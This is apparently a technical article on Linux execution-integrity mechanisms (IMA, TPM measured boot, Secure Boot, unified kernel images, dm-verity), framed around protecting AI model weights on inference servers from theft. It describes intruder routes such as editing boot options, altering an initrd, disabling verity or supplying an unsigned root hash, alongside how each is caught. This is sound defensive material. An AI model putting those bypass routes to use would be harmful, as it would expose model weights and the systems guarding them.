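# Execution integrity on Linux hosts: IMA, dm-verity and measured boot

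## What a machine must check before it runs a program

A computer has execution integrity if it runs only the software its owner has approved. Linux does not enforce this by default and will run any file that a user marks as executable, whoever wrote it. Over the past two decades, developers have added several mechanisms to address this. Some check a program, or the disk image it comes from, and block it if the check fails. Others let the program start but record it in a form that a second machine can verify later.

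Phones and network appliances have used such checks for years. AI companies have a newer reason to want them, which is to protect model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, because anyone who copies the weights has the model. The research organisation RAND has defined five security levels for weights. Systems at the top two, SL4 and SL5, should withstand theft attempts by state-sponsored groups and, at SL5, by the most capable nation-states. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), RAND wants the code that handles weights at those levels to be prespecified, audited and signed. To enforce this, the machine must be able to tell such code from any other.

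### One server program and one copying tool

An inference node is a server with GPUs that runs a trained model to answer users' requests. It holds the model's weights and has one approved job, running the inference server program. If an intruder gets in, say with an administrator's stolen password, and tries to run a small tool that reads the weights and sends them out over the network, will the node run it?

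If it does, and the tool has enough privilege, little else prevents the tool from reading the model's weights. Encrypting the weights on disk helps against someone who steals the disk, but it does not help here because the node has to decrypt them to use them. Inference needs direct access to every weight, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic judge that methods for computing on encrypted numbers are not yet usable at the necessary scale and speed. The unencrypted weights therefore stay in the node's memory for as long as the model is serving.

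File permissions are the next obstacle, but a weak one. Linux gives each file an owner and a list of who may read it, but it exempts root, the administrator account. It divides root's powers into units called capabilities. According to the Linux manual page *capabilities(7)*, one of them, CAP_DAC_OVERRIDE, lets a process bypass the read, write and execute checks on files. An older edition, Karlosoft's *Manual of CAPABILITIES(7)*, lists two more: CAP_SYS_PTRACE, which lets a process trace any other process and so inspect its memory, and CAP_SYS_MODULE, which lets it load new code into the kernel. Root normally has all three, but the tool may not need root. If it runs under the same account as the inference server, it can open any weight file the server can.

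### The layers of the node

When the node powers on, it first runs its firmware, which is code stored in a flash chip on the mainboard (UEFI on current servers, BIOS on older ones). The firmware sets up memory and devices, then starts the bootloader. It can change the bootloader or the kernel before either runs. On x86 servers, part of the firmware also stays in memory and runs in a processor mode that the kernel cannot inspect.

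The bootloader, often GRUB, loads the kernel from disk into memory with a line of options, then jumps to it. A malicious bootloader can load a different kernel, or load the right one with its protections switched off. In *Design and Implementation of a TCG-based Integrity Measurement Architecture*, the IBM paper that introduced Linux's main measurement system, Sailer, Zhang and colleagues (2004) wrote that the BIOS and bootloader "can alter the system in arbitrary ways".

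The kernel then runs until shutdown. It allocates memory, drives the devices and starts every process, so it can read or change any byte of any process, including the inference server. Root processes must go through the kernel, but an unrestricted kernel grants nearly all their requests, including requests to load a module, which then runs as part of the kernel. Root on such a node therefore has almost as much control as the kernel. This also limits how well software can isolate the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that a second kernel module could disable or bypass a module that isolates a process. Ordinary user processes can normally affect only the files and processes of their own account.

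A rented cloud machine has one more layer beneath the customer's kernel, the hypervisor, which divides a physical server into virtual ones. Cohere's *Security Model*, which describes the AI company's hosted service, treats the infrastructure provider as a party that "can read anything in host memory" unless the service uses confidential computing. In confidential computing, the processor encrypts and isolates a virtual machine's memory.

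Three devices beside this stack run code of their own:

- The baseboard management controller (BMC) is a small separate computer for remote administration. It can restart the server and offer it a different disk to boot from, and on many machines it can rewrite the firmware.
- The network card can read and write main memory directly, without going through the processor. Engineers call this direct memory access, or DMA. The kernel can confine it with a hardware unit, the IOMMU, if someone has configured that unit properly.
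- The GPU has the same kind of access to main memory and also keeps a working copy of the weights in its own. Its firmware and driver therefore belong on any list of things to check.

If the kernel refuses to run the copying tool, that refusal can be trusted only if the kernel is the one the company installed. That depends on the bootloader, which depends on the firmware. Sailer and colleagues started from this chain of dependencies. A program's report that it is intact can't be trusted, because an attacker may have altered the report, and the same is true of the kernel and the BIOS. The check must therefore rely on something that none of them can alter.

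### Hashes, signatures and the TPM

The basic tool is the cryptographic hash, a function that turns a file of any size into a short fixed-length number. The same file always gives the same number, and changing one bit of the file gives a completely different one. Nobody should be able to construct a file that has a given hash, or two files that share one. Sailer and colleagues used SHA-1, which produces 160-bit hashes. Researchers can now make two files with the same SHA-1 hash, which would let an attacker get one file approved and run the other, so current systems should use SHA-256 or a stronger hash.

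A digital signature also shows who vouches for the file. The signer hashes the file and uses a private key to compute a signature from the hash. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly this file, so the private key never needs to be on the node.

A machine can identify approved code by its hash or by its signer. A list of approved hashes is precise, but someone must update it with every software release. Approving a signing key covers all future releases, but also every old release with a known vulnerability. According to the Trusted Computing Group's *Trusted Platform Module Library* (2019), a specification from the industry consortium that standardises TPM hardware, the usual remedy is to record both the hash and the signer, so that a verifier can stop trusting one bad version without rejecting the vendor's other releases.

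The Trusted Platform Module, or TPM, is a component whose internal state is separate from the computer it reports on, and software can reach it only through a defined set of commands. Some TPMs are separate chips on a slow bus, while others are code that runs on the main processor in a special mode, with memory that the kernel cannot access. The Trusted Computing Group's current specification, listed on its *TPM 2.0 Library* page, is Version 185, from March 2026. The group calls the TPM a "root of trust", meaning a part that people have to trust because they could not detect its misbehaviour. The first code to run at power-on, which makes the first measurement, is another root of trust.

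Inside the TPM are the Platform Configuration Registers, or PCRs. Software cannot write a value of its choice into a PCR. It can only "extend" it:

`PCR_new = H(PCR_old || m)`

Here H is the hash function, m is a measurement (typically the hash of a file about to run), and || joins two strings of bytes end to end. The TPM computes the result and stores it in place of the old value.

Suppose the example node records four things in one register, in this order: its firmware (m1), its kernel (m2), the inference server (m3) and the copying tool (m4). The register starts at zero. A real node records far more, in several registers, but the principle is the same.

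```
P1 = H(0  || m1)
P2 = H(P1 || m2)
P3 = H(P2 || m3)
P4 = H(P3 || m4)
```

P3 is the value of a clean node. The tool is now running, perhaps as root, and the intruder would like P3 back. No command writes it. The intruder can extend the register again, but that yields H(P4 || x) for some x, and finding an x that makes this equal P3 means inverting the hash function. With SHA-256 that takes something like 2^256 attempts. Returning the register to zero takes a reboot. (Current TPMs do have a couple of registers that software can reset on a running machine, but boot measurements and IMA do not use them.)

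A PCR is a single number from which the individual measurements cannot be recovered, so the node also keeps a log of them in ordinary memory. An intruder who controls the kernel can delete the line for m4 from that log, but the TPM will still report P4 in a signed statement called a quote. When a verifier, the machine that checks the record, recomputes the chain from the altered log, it will get P3, which does not match the quote.

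This works only if the kernel extends the PCR before the tool executes its first instruction. As *Measurement Mechanism*, the relevant part of the IBM paper, puts it, "Once a malicious component gains control, it is too late to hide" its existence. A tool that then takes over the kernel cannot remove its own entry, but it can stop the kernel from recording whatever comes next. A reboot also wipes the register. Sailer and colleagues noticed that a machine could pass a check, be compromised, reboot and pass the next check with an identical record. Their remedy was to add the value of a TPM counter, which only increases, to the record at each boot.

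### Recording a program or refusing it

Measurement alone does not stop the copying tool. A node that only measures will compute the tool's hash, extend the PCR, add a line to the log, and run the tool, which then starts sending out the weights. The company finds out when its verifier next requests the record, which may be a minute or a day later. This is by design, because the Trusted Computing Group's philosophy allows a platform to enter any state, including an insecure one, as long as it reports that state accurately.

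A node that enforces compares the file with an approved hash or signature and returns "Permission denied" if it finds no match. IMA, the kernel's Integrity Measurement Architecture, can measure or enforce, and its developers call enforcement "appraisal". According to the IMA documentation's *IMA and EVM Concepts*, measurement requires a TPM and an independent verifier, while appraisal is local and needs neither.

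Enforcement looks more valuable than measurement for keeping weights secret, because nobody can recall a stolen copy. Sailer and colleagues preferred measurement because the parties who cared about a server's integrity in their setting were outsiders with different requirements, such as the customers of an online bookshop, and letting outsiders dictate what a machine may boot would give them an easy way to take it out of service. That argument mostly doesn't apply to an inference node, where one company usually both sets the rules and runs the verifier.

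Enforcement alone leaves a serious gap because it happens inside the node, and a node whose kernel an intruder has replaced can look healthy from the outside. Measurement can expose the replacement. It can also prevent harm if the company withholds the key to the weights until it has verified the measurement record.

### What a passed check leaves open

Both kinds of check normally happen when the kernel loads a file, and neither monitors the program afterwards. IMA will not detect changes made to a program in memory after it has checked the program's file, and its documentation puts such attacks out of scope. Sailer and colleagues likewise exclude malicious DMA transfers that overwrite the kernel. On the example node, the intruder may therefore not need a copying tool. If the inference server has a bug that lets an outsider run instructions inside its process, those instructions arrive as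 network data. The kernel loads no new file and computes no new hash, and the hijacked process already has the weights in its memory.

The program in that case was the approved one, with the right hash and a valid signature. Approval shows which program is running and perhaps who signed it, but not that the program is free of bugs or that its author was honest. An early example is the IBM 4758, a tamper-resistant coprocessor that ran a single application and enforced signatures on everything it loaded, which is stricter than most inference nodes will ever be. Sailer and colleagues noted that attackers had still compromised applications on it through inputs that the applications handled badly.

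A short list of approved software also protects a node better than a long one, even when every program on the long list is genuine. Every general-purpose Linux installation includes programs, signed by the distributor, that can copy files and send them over a network. If the node's list includes those programs, an intruder can use them instead of bringing other tools.

### From the IBM prototype to IPE

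Checked booting is older than IMA, but earlier systems stopped at the operating system. In 2004, Sailer and colleagues extended measurement to applications. Their change to Linux took about 4,000 lines of code, and their results suggested that the record would stay manageable, with under 500 entries on an author's workstation and about 250 on a typical web server. The measuring part of IMA entered the official kernel with version 2.6.30 in 2009, according to Linux IMA's *Linux Integrity Subsystem* page. Enforcement followed in 2012. Linux 3.2 added the Extended Verification Module (EVM), which protects the file metadata where IMA keeps its approved hashes and signatures, and Linux 3.7 added IMA appraisal. Linux 3.4, released the same year, added dm-verity, which developers of Google's Chrome OS wrote to check a whole read-only disk image, block by block, against a single hash.

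The newest of these mechanisms is Integrity Policy Enforcement (IPE), which Microsoft developed and Linus Torvalds merged for Linux 6.12 in September 2024. IPE bases its decisions on properties of a file or its storage that cannot change, such as whether the file is on a disk image protected by dm-verity, and not on file names or labels. Its developers considered extending IMA instead but decided against it, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *Integrity Policy Enforcement (IPE)*, partly because the changes might have broken existing users' systems and partly because they wanted to keep the enforcement policy separate from the measurement policy. Phoronix's *Linux 6.12 Landing Integrity Policy Enforcement "IPE" Module* reported that IPE is meant for fixed-function systems such as firewalls, and less for general PCs and servers that run software from many vendors. An inference node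 with one approved server program is closer to the firewall, though the drivers, libraries and administration tools that the program needs weaken the comparison.

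## Measured boot and Secure Boot: from power-on to the kernel

IMA and IPE are parts of the kernel, so neither can protect a node that has started the wrong kernel. Measured boot and Secure Boot cover the earlier steps. In a measured boot, each stage hashes the next one, extends a PCR with the hash and only then starts it. With Secure Boot, the firmware refuses to start any boot program that lacks a trusted signature. A server can use either or both.

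### The first code to run

Each boot stage can hash the next, but no earlier stage exists to hash the first firmware code. Some firmware hashes itself, but an altered copy could record the original's hash instead of its own.

The Trusted Computing Group's *TCG PC Client Platform Firmware Profile Specification* (2023), which sets out what firmware must measure and where, calls this code the static root of trust for measurement. Only the manufacturer's update process may change it. The specification also ties the TPM's reset to the processor's. If software could reset the TPM alone, an intruder could clear the PCRs on a running node and then extend them with the hashes of a clean boot. If the first code fails to initialise the TPM, later code could do so and record a false history. The firmware must then make the TPM unreachable until the next power cycle, or reboot or disable the machine.

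An attacker who can rewrite the flash chip can ignore a specification's rules, so manufacturers add hardware outside the chip to check the first code. With Intel Boot Guard, the processor first loads a small module signed by Intel. This module hashes the first part of the firmware and compares the result with a manifest signed by the server's manufacturer. The processor checks the manufacturer's key against a hash stored in one-time fuses. Depending on how the manufacturer set the fuses, Boot Guard records the result, refuses to run altered firmware, or does both. According to Intel's list of PCR definitions, Boot Guard also extends PCR 0 with its own configuration and with data identifying the module and the manifests, so a verifier can detect a server running with weaker settings.

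If hardware makes the first measurement, PCR 0 does not start at zero:

`PCR0 = H(0...04 || H(first component))`

The 4 stands for locality 4, a range of addresses that the platform reserves for its hardware to communicate with the TPM. Ordinary software cannot produce this starting value. The log must include it because a verifier needs it to recompute PCR 0.

On other servers, either a separate security chip or the BMC checks the flash contents before releasing the processor from reset. *Attestation Security*, part of the documentation for the open-source remote attestation system Keylime, uses a server that relies on the BMC as its main example. Trust in the boot process then depends on the BMC, which often has its own network port. The document also warns that a rented virtual machine typically has no equivalent hardware beneath it, so the customer has to trust the cloud provider's entire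 infrastructure.

### From the firmware to the kernel

From the first code onward, each program must measure its successor before handing over control. The first code records its own version and the hash of the remaining firmware in PCR 0. The main firmware then hashes its settings and the boot order into PCR 1. Network cards, storage controllers and GPUs often supply drivers that run on the main processor during boot, and the firmware hashes these drivers into PCR 2 before starting them.

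Measured boot covers the code that runs inside those devices less well. The specification recommends, but does not require, that firmware collect measurements from devices that support SPDM, a protocol that lets a device report on its own firmware. The log will contain the boot driver that a GPU supplies, but perhaps not the code running on the GPU itself. Some devices also accept updates while the server is running, which leaves the recorded value out of date until the next boot. The main firmware must at least try to detect the BMC and record its presence.

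Next, the firmware picks a boot device and records the attempt in PCR 4. It extends PCRs 0 to 7 with a fixed value called a separator, which marks the end of its preparations, then hashes the bootloader into PCR 4 and starts it. The TPM does not check who sends it a measurement, so root can still extend PCR 0 on a running node, but a verifier can reject a firmware event that comes after the separator. Some firmware omits the separator, so newer versions of systemd, the program that starts services on most Linux distributions, add a second barrier once the operating system is up.

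On a conventional Linux server, the bootloader consists of two programs, shim and GRUB. The firmware starts shim, a small program described below, which hashes GRUB into PCR 4 and starts it. TianoCore's *Other Trusted Boot chains* explains that GRUB extends the chain from the firmware into the operating system. GRUB records its commands and the kernel's command line in PCR 8, and every file it reads in PCR 9. Those files include the kernel and the initrd, a small file system that the kernel unpacks into memory. The initrd contains the first programs to run, such as the ones that find and mount the real disk. Once the kernel is running, IMA uses PCR 10.

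The specification places no requirements on bootloaders. A bootloader that starts a kernel without measuring it breaks the chain, leaving only the bootloader's own hash in PCR 4. A verifier therefore has to know which bootloaders measure what they start, and reject the others.

The table below combines the specification's assignments with the UAPI Group's *UAPI.7 Linux TPM PCR Registry*, in which Linux developers list the components that use each register. PCRs 11 to 13 are used for unified kernel images, which package the kernel and related boot components in one file.

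| PCR | Who extends it | Contents | What commonly changes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | First code, firmware | Mainboard firmware code and version | Firmware update |
| 1 | Firmware | Settings, boot order, processor microcode | New setting or replaced hardware |
| 2 | Firmware | Boot drivers from plug-in cards | New card, or a card moved to another slot |
| 3 | Firmware, card drivers | Settings of those drivers | Reconfigured storage controller |
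| 4 | Firmware, shim | Boot attempts and boot programs | Bootloader update |
| 5 | Firmware, bootloader | Partition table, bootloader settings | Repartitioned disk |
| 6 | Server manufacturer | Manufacturer's own data | Depends on the manufacturer |
| 7 | Firmware, shim | Secure Boot state, key databases, keys that approved the boot programs | Database update, or Secure Boot switched off |
| 8 | GRUB | Commands, kernel command line | Edited kernel option |
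| 9 | GRUB, kernel | Files that GRUB reads, initrd | Kernel or initrd update |
| 11 | Stub of the unified image, systemd | Each part of the image, boot phases | New image |
| 12 | Stub of the unified image, systemd-boot | Outside command line, credentials, add-ons | Different option or add-on |
| 13 | Stub of the unified image | Extension images for the initrd | New extension |

### Replaying the log

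The firmware passes its event log to the operating system, and Linux normally makes it available as a file, `/sys/kernel/security/tpm0/binary_bios_measurements`. A real log has dozens of entries. Suppose that a node starts with shim and GRUB, and that its log contains only these three:

| Event | PCR | Description | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | shim, with the disk path it came from | h1 |
| 2 | 4 | GRUB | h2 |
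| 3 | 8 | `root=/dev/sda2 module.sig_enforce=1` | h3 |

The third entry is the kernel command line. Its second option tells the kernel to refuse modules without a valid signature. The registers take these values in turn:

```
event 1:   A1 = H(0  || h1)     PCR 4 = A1
event 2:   A2 = H(A1 || h2)     PCR 4 = A2
event 3:   B1 = H(0  || h3)     PCR 8 = B1
```

The verifier receives the log and a quote containing A2 and B1. It sets its own copies of the two registers to zero and repeats each extension in log order. If the results match A2 and B1, nobody has removed, altered or reordered the logged hashes for either register.

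That shows the list of hashes is accurate, but not that the programs are acceptable. The verifier still has to look up h1 and h2 among its approved values, then hash the text in event 3 and confirm that the result is h3. It can't trust the descriptions, because the hashes don't cover all of them. For example, h1 covers the shim file but not the disk path beside it, so an intruder could change that path in the log and the replay would still succeed.

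Suppose the intruder deletes `module.sig_enforce=1` from GRUB's boot menu. The text has a new hash, h3', and PCR 8 becomes B1' = H(0 || h3'). PCR 4 is still A2 because the shim and GRUB files are unchanged. Restoring the old log entry would not hide the edit, since the quote contains B1'. If the intruder edits GRUB's configuration file instead, PCR 9 also changes, because GRUB hashes that file when it reads it.

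A verifier must also check programs that appear to have failed. When one boot device does not work, the firmware tries the next, and PCR 4 covers both attempts. The Trusted Computing Group warns verifiers not to disregard the first program in such a log, because it could have added the later entries itself to appear to have given up control.

### One file for kernel, initrd and command line

Linux distributors sign GRUB and the kernel, but a conventional server usually builds its own initrd, and nobody signs that initrd or the kernel command line. Someone with root can add a copying tool to the initrd and reboot. The modified initrd will change PCR 9, but Secure Boot will not prevent the tool from running.

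A unified kernel image closes this gap. According to the UAPI Group's *UAPI.5 Unified Kernel Image*, it is a single UEFI program that can contain the kernel, the initrd, the command line and a small starter program called a stub, so that one signature protects all of them and their combination. The firmware can start it directly, without GRUB.

The firmware hashes the whole file into PCR 4, as systemd's manual explains. The stub then hashes the parts again into PCR 11, in a fixed order, recording the name of each part and then its contents. For an image with only the three main parts, the measurements are:

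```
H(".linux"),   H(kernel)
H(".cmdline"), H(command line)
H(".initrd"),  H(initrd)
```

The second set of measurements exists because PCR 4 also covers boot attempts and any other bootloader that ran, which makes its value hard to predict. The stub's measurements in PCR 11 depend only on the image, so whoever builds the image can calculate them in advance, sign the expected value and store the signature in the same file, in a section called `.pcrsig`. The stub doesn't measure this section, because the signature would then have to cover a value that depended on the signature itself. As the system starts, systemd extends PCR 11 with words such as "enter-initrd" and "ready", so the register also shows how far the boot has progressed.

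If someone edits the command line inside the image, PCRs 4 and 11 change and the signature becomes invalid. According to systemd's documentation, the stub ignores a command line passed from outside the image if Secure Boot is on and the image already contains one. Otherwise the stub uses it and records it in PCR 12.

Administrators can still extend an image with add-ons, which are separate signed files that may append kernel options or another initrd. The stub accepts any add-on with a trusted signature. A company that signs a debugging add-on for its test machines should therefore use a key that its inference nodes do not trust.

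### Secure Boot, shim and revocation

Secure Boot relies on four sets of data that the firmware stores:

- The platform key (PK) belongs to whoever controls the machine's Secure Boot settings, initially its manufacturer. It authorises changes to the next set.
- Key exchange keys (KEK) authorise changes to the two databases below.
- The allowed database (db) holds certificates and hashes of programs that may run.
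- The forbidden database (dbx) holds certificates and hashes of programs that may not, even if db would allow them.

Most machines come with Microsoft's certificates in db, and Microsoft signs shim rather than every Linux distributor's kernels. Shim contains the distributor's own certificate and uses it to check GRUB and the kernel, so the distributor can release a new kernel without asking Microsoft to sign it.

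Shim also accepts Machine Owner Keys. An administrator adds these, normally by confirming the change on the server's console at the next boot. A company needs one if it compiles its own kernel or uses a GPU driver that the distributor has not signed. Shim records these keys in PCR 14. The matching private key should stay off the node, because an intruder who finds it there can sign a kernel that shim will accept.

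Revocation is the weak part of this system. Old signed versions with known flaws stay valid, and an attacker can copy one to a machine that never had it. The dbx can block these versions, but usually by hash, so each build needs its own entry. The CERT Coordination Center's *Microsoft-signed UEFI shim bootloaders vulnerable to Secure Boot bypass* (2026) lists eleven builds for revocation, most of them based on shim 0.9 or earlier. Several vendors had made their own versions of shim and not updated them after the original project fixed its flaws.

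Shim's developers introduced Secure Boot Advanced Targeting (SBAT) to make revocation easier. Each boot program carries a generation number for each component it contains, and developers increase a component's number when they fix a serious flaw in it. Shim keeps a list of minimum generations. If the minimum for GRUB rises from 3 to 4, shim refuses every GRUB build of generation 3 or lower, whoever built it. SBAT cannot revoke shims that predate it, so those still need dbx entries.

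The CERT Coordination Center advises administrators to update boot programs and db before applying revocations to dbx, because a machine updated in the reverse order may fail to start. On a large cluster, that could put many nodes out of service at once. This is a reason to test each update on a few machines first, though any delay leaves the old boot programs usable for longer.

### What each mechanism catches

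The two mechanisms respond differently to the same change. The table assumes that a verifier checks every relevant PCR.

| Change to the node | Secure Boot | Measured boot |
|---|---|---|
| Unsigned bootloader | Refuses to start it | Need not record it, since it never runs |
| Old signed bootloader with a known flaw | Starts it unless dbx or SBAT blocks it | PCR 4 changes |
| Edited command line in GRUB | Starts the kernel | PCR 8 changes |
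| Altered initrd on a conventional server | Starts the kernel | PCR 9 changes |
| Altered unified kernel image | Refuses to start it | PCRs 4 and 11 change if Secure Boot is off |
| Secure Boot switched off | Checks nothing | PCR 7 changes |

Like any local enforcement, Secure Boot acts immediately but proves nothing to an outsider. It also treats all programs with valid signatures alike, whereas measured boot identifies the exact version. Keylime therefore advises verifiers to compare the bootloader's hash with a list of current versions and not to rely on Secure Boot.

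PCR 7 covers the Secure Boot settings and the database entry that approved each program, but not the program's hash. If an intruder replaces the bootloader with an older one from the same signer, PCR 7 may not change. A policy that checks only PCR 7 therefore accepts nearly everything Secure Boot accepts. Such policies are popular because they keep working after ordinary software updates, but they are too loose for a node that should run one known image.

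The owner of such a node can tighten Secure Boot by replacing the factory keys with the company's own, so that the firmware starts only images the company has signed. On GPU servers, plug-in cards often carry boot drivers signed by Microsoft, and the firmware will reject those too unless the company adds them to db.

### Starting a node over the network

Data centers rarely install servers from a disk or USB stick. A new node instead asks the network for a program to start, using the older PXE method or the newer HTTP boot. The process goes through these steps:

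1. The firmware starts the network card's driver. It hashes the driver into PCR 2 if it came from the card, or PCR 0 if it is part of the mainboard firmware.
2. The node broadcasts a request for an address. A server replies with one, plus the location of a boot program. This is a file name for PXE and a web address for HTTP boot.
3. The firmware downloads the program, by the simple file-transfer protocol TFTP under PXE or by HTTP. If Secure Boot is on, it checks the signature. It then hashes the program into PCR 4 and starts it, just as it would a program from disk.
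4. If the program is shim, it fetches GRUB, which downloads a kernel and an initrd and records its commands and files in PCRs 8 and 9. A unified kernel image needs no further downloads to start the kernel.

PXE code may also record data it has loaded in PCR 5.

PXE does not authenticate the server, so another machine on the same network can answer first and offer a program of its choice. Secure Boot restricts that choice to signed programs. But if the program is a genuine shim and GRUB, the false server can still supply its own unsigned initrd and command line. HTTP boot can use HTTPS, which lets the firmware check the server's certificate if an administrator has installed the right certificate authority. A unified kernel image is safer with either method because its signature covers the initrd and command line as well as the kernel.

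The hash in PCR 4 identifies the program but not the server that sent it. The log entry records the network path, but the hash does not cover it, just as it did not cover shim's disk path. Matching hashes therefore show that the node received the right files, which is enough for most purposes, though the files may have come from the wrong server.

A node that installs itself over the network and then restarts from disk produces two different sets of PCR values. The verifier needs approved values for both, and should give the installer fewer permissions than the installed system. PCR 1 can also differ between otherwise identical nodes, because it includes the boot entries, and a network boot entry usually contains the network card's unique hardware address.

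### Coping with updates

A firmware update changes PCR 0, as it should, but the new value alone does not show whether the firmware came from the manufacturer or an attacker. A dbx update changes PCR 7, and a new kernel changes PCR 9 or 11. A verifier that compares final PCR values with a fixed list will therefore reject healthy nodes after any of these updates.

The manufacturer can help by publishing a Reference Integrity Manifest, a signed statement of the measurements to expect from a given firmware release. If none is available, an administrator can update one node, inspect it and use its log as a model. Keylime's policy tool turns such a log into a draft policy that the administrator can make more general. This is convenient, but the resulting policy also accepts anything that was already wrong with the model node.

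Administrators can also calculate the PCR values before an update if they have the new files and know the order in which the node will measure them. The specification requires firmware to keep the same order from one boot to the next, and it bars serial numbers from PCR 1 so that identical machines can share a value. Actual firmware does not always follow the specification. The UAPI Group notes that PCR 1 typically does contain serial numbers, and systemd's developers found that many machines fail to measure hardware tables that the specification expects them to measure. Dasharo, an open-source firmware project, publishes a guide to reconstructing PCR values, but cautions that a mismatch does not necessarily indicate a firmware fault, because GRUB and shim also add measurements.

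During a staged update, the verifier has to accept both old and new values. It should drop the old ones as soon as the last node has updated. Otherwise an intruder can reinstall the old firmware, with its flaws, and still pass verification.

Signed policies avoid much of this list-keeping. The builder of a unified kernel image signs the PCR 11 value that the image will produce. A node's TPM can then hold a key and release it for any PCR 11 value that the builder has signed, so the next image works without a change on the node. Because the node trusts a signer instead of a hash, an old image with a valid signature also works until someone changes the signing key or adds a version check. The method doesn't help with PCR 0, because the image builder does not control its contents.

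### Restarting the chain with a late launch

The boot chain includes a lot of firmware that a company did not write and often cannot inspect. A late launch lets a running machine start a new chain without rebooting. Intel processors do this with the SENTER instruction, and AMD has an equivalent. The instruction halts the other processor cores, protects a small region of memory from devices, and has the hardware measure the code there before running it. That code can then measure and start a kernel or hypervisor.

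The new chain has its own registers, PCRs 17 to 22, according to TianoCore's *TCG Trusted Boot Chain in EDK II*. Alexander, Petz and colleagues, in *Predictable and Scalable Remote Attestation*, describe how a verifier can recognise it. After an ordinary reset these PCRs contain all ones, and SENTER sets them to zero before the first measurement:

```
no late launch:      PCR 17 = 1111...1
after late launch:   PCR 17 = H(0 || m)
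```

Here m is the first measurement, and later measurements follow in the usual way. Software cannot set the register to zero on its own, so it cannot produce H(0 || m) without the instruction.

The Trusted Computing Group treats the two chains as separate, with only the TPM in common, and a verifier may rely on either or both. On an x86 server, some firmware code stays in memory through the late launch and can interfere with the new kernel unless the platform confines it. If the platform does confine it, a company that cares only about the late-launched kernel could ignore PCR 0 and stop tracking firmware releases. Otherwise, the verifier still needs PCR 0.

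## dm-verity: checking a disk image block by block

After a node starts an approved kernel, the kernel loads programs from a disk that the boot chain has not checked. dm-verity checks each block of that disk as the kernel reads it. Hashing the whole disk at boot instead would take about 43 seconds for an 8 GiB system image read at 200 MB a second, and would miss any later change. dm-verity belongs to the device mapper, the part of Linux that creates virtual disks on top of real ones. When a program reads from the virtual disk, dm-verity fetches the matching block from the real disk and passes it on only if its hash is correct.

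### Building the tree

The builder divides the disk image into blocks, usually of 4 KiB, and hashes each one. A SHA-256 hash takes 32 bytes, so 128 of them fit into a 4 KiB block. The builder then hashes these hash blocks, packs the new hashes into further blocks, and repeats this until one block remains. The hash of that block is the root hash, and the blocks of hashes form a hash tree, or Merkle tree. Each hash also covers a salt, a fixed public value that makes the same data produce different hashes in different images.

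An 8 GiB image has these levels:

| Level | Number of blocks | Data that one block covers |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 2,097,152 | 4 KiB |
| Lowest hash level | 16,384 | 512 KiB |
| Middle hash level | 128 | 64 MiB |
| Top hash level | 1 | 8 GiB |

The tree therefore needs 16,384 + 128 + 1 = 16,513 blocks, which is about 64.5 MiB or 0.8% of the image. The builder can store it after the data or on another partition, and only its 32-byte root hash needs protection. The Linux kernel documentation's *dm-verity* page tells users to make sure they can trust this hash, as "there is no other authenticity beyond this point".

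### Reading one block

Suppose part of the inference server program is in data block 1,000,000. Counting from zero, the path from that block to the root hash is:

```
data block 1,000,000        hash is entry 64 of lowest-level block 7,812
lowest-level block 7,812    hash is entry 4 of middle-level block 61
middle-level block 61       hash is entry 61 of the top block
top block                   hash is the root hash
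```

The kernel computes H(salt || data block) and compares the result with entry 64. That entry can be trusted only if the block containing it is intact, so the kernel also checks block 7,812 against its parent, the parent against the top block, and the top block against the root hash. The read fails if any comparison fails.

Suppose an intruder writes directly to the real disk and changes one bit of the server program. The data block's hash no longer matches entry 64. The intruder can update entry 64, but this changes the hash of block 7,812. Updating the next two levels in the same way leaves a top block whose hash differs from the root hash, which the kernel received at boot and keeps in its own memory. To pass the check, the intruder would have to find a different block with the same SHA-256 hash, which nobody knows how to do.

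The kernel rarely has to follow the whole path, because it keeps verified hash blocks in memory and stops at the first one it finds there. In read-heavy workloads, this works for more than 99% of lookups, according to *On Scalable Integrity Checking for Secure Cloud Disks* (2024).

Writing takes far more work, because each write changes every hash on the path. In the same paper's test of a hash tree on a writable disk, with a workload of 99% writes, throughput was nearly 60% lower than with encryption alone on a 16 MB disk and 75% lower on a 4 TB one. dm-verity avoids this slowdown by being read-only. In a writable version, every write would also change the root hash, and nobody could have approved the new one in advance.

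### Where the root hash gets its authority

An intruder who can choose the root hash controls everything on the volume. They can build an image that contains the copying tool, compute its hash tree and give the kernel the new root hash. Every read will then pass verification. The kernel must therefore get the root hash from a source the intruder can't alter, and there are two common ways to arrange this.

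The first way to protect the root hash is to make it part of the boot chain. Microsoft describes putting it either on the kernel command line or inside the initrd of a confidential VM. On the command line, it is written as `roothash=` followed by 64 hexadecimal digits. systemd can also use this value to find the partitions that hold the data and the hash tree. In a unified kernel image, the signature covers this option along with the kernel. On a conventional server with GRUB, a changed root hash alters PCR 8 but does not stop the boot.

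The intruder may not need a new root hash, because another systemd option, `systemd.verity=no`, disables the program that sets up dm-verity. The node can then mount the same partition unchecked, so the whole command line needs protection, not just the hash.

The second arrangement is to sign the root hash. The kernel verifies the signature when it creates the virtual disk, using certificates from one of its keyrings, which are lists of keys held in memory. A patch for Yocto, a toolkit for building embedded Linux systems, gives one reason to do this even when the hash is already in the initrd (Zaki, 2026, *dm-verity: add PKCS#7 root hash signature support*). The patch addresses time-of-check to time-of-use attacks, in which someone changes a value after one program checks it and before another uses it. If the kernel checks the signature when it uses the hash, it can detect such a change.

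The choice of keyring determines who can approve an image:

| Keyring | Where its certificates come from | Can it gain certificates while the node runs? |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in | Whoever compiled the kernel | No |
| Secondary | The built-in keyring and, on many systems, Machine Owner Keys | Yes, if a certificate already in it has signed the new one |
| Platform | The firmware's db | No |
| `.dm-verity` | Programs that run during boot | Only until one of them seals it |

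Boccassi (2024), in *dm verity: add support for signature verification with platform keyring*, proposed the platform keyring for companies that put their own certificates in db. It would be a poor choice on a server with factory settings, where db contains Microsoft's certificates. Brauner's *dm-verity: add dm-verity keyring* added the last keyring to the kernel in January 2026 so that systemd could load keys trusted only for disk images. By default, the kernel seals this keyring while it is empty.

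A signature protects the node only if the kernel requires one. The dm-verity setting `require_signatures` enforces this, but it is off by default. When it is off, the kernel accepts an unsigned root hash, so an intruder with root can create a dm-verity disk from their own image. IPE can separately stop code on that disk from running, by permitting execution only from volumes whose root hash has a valid signature.

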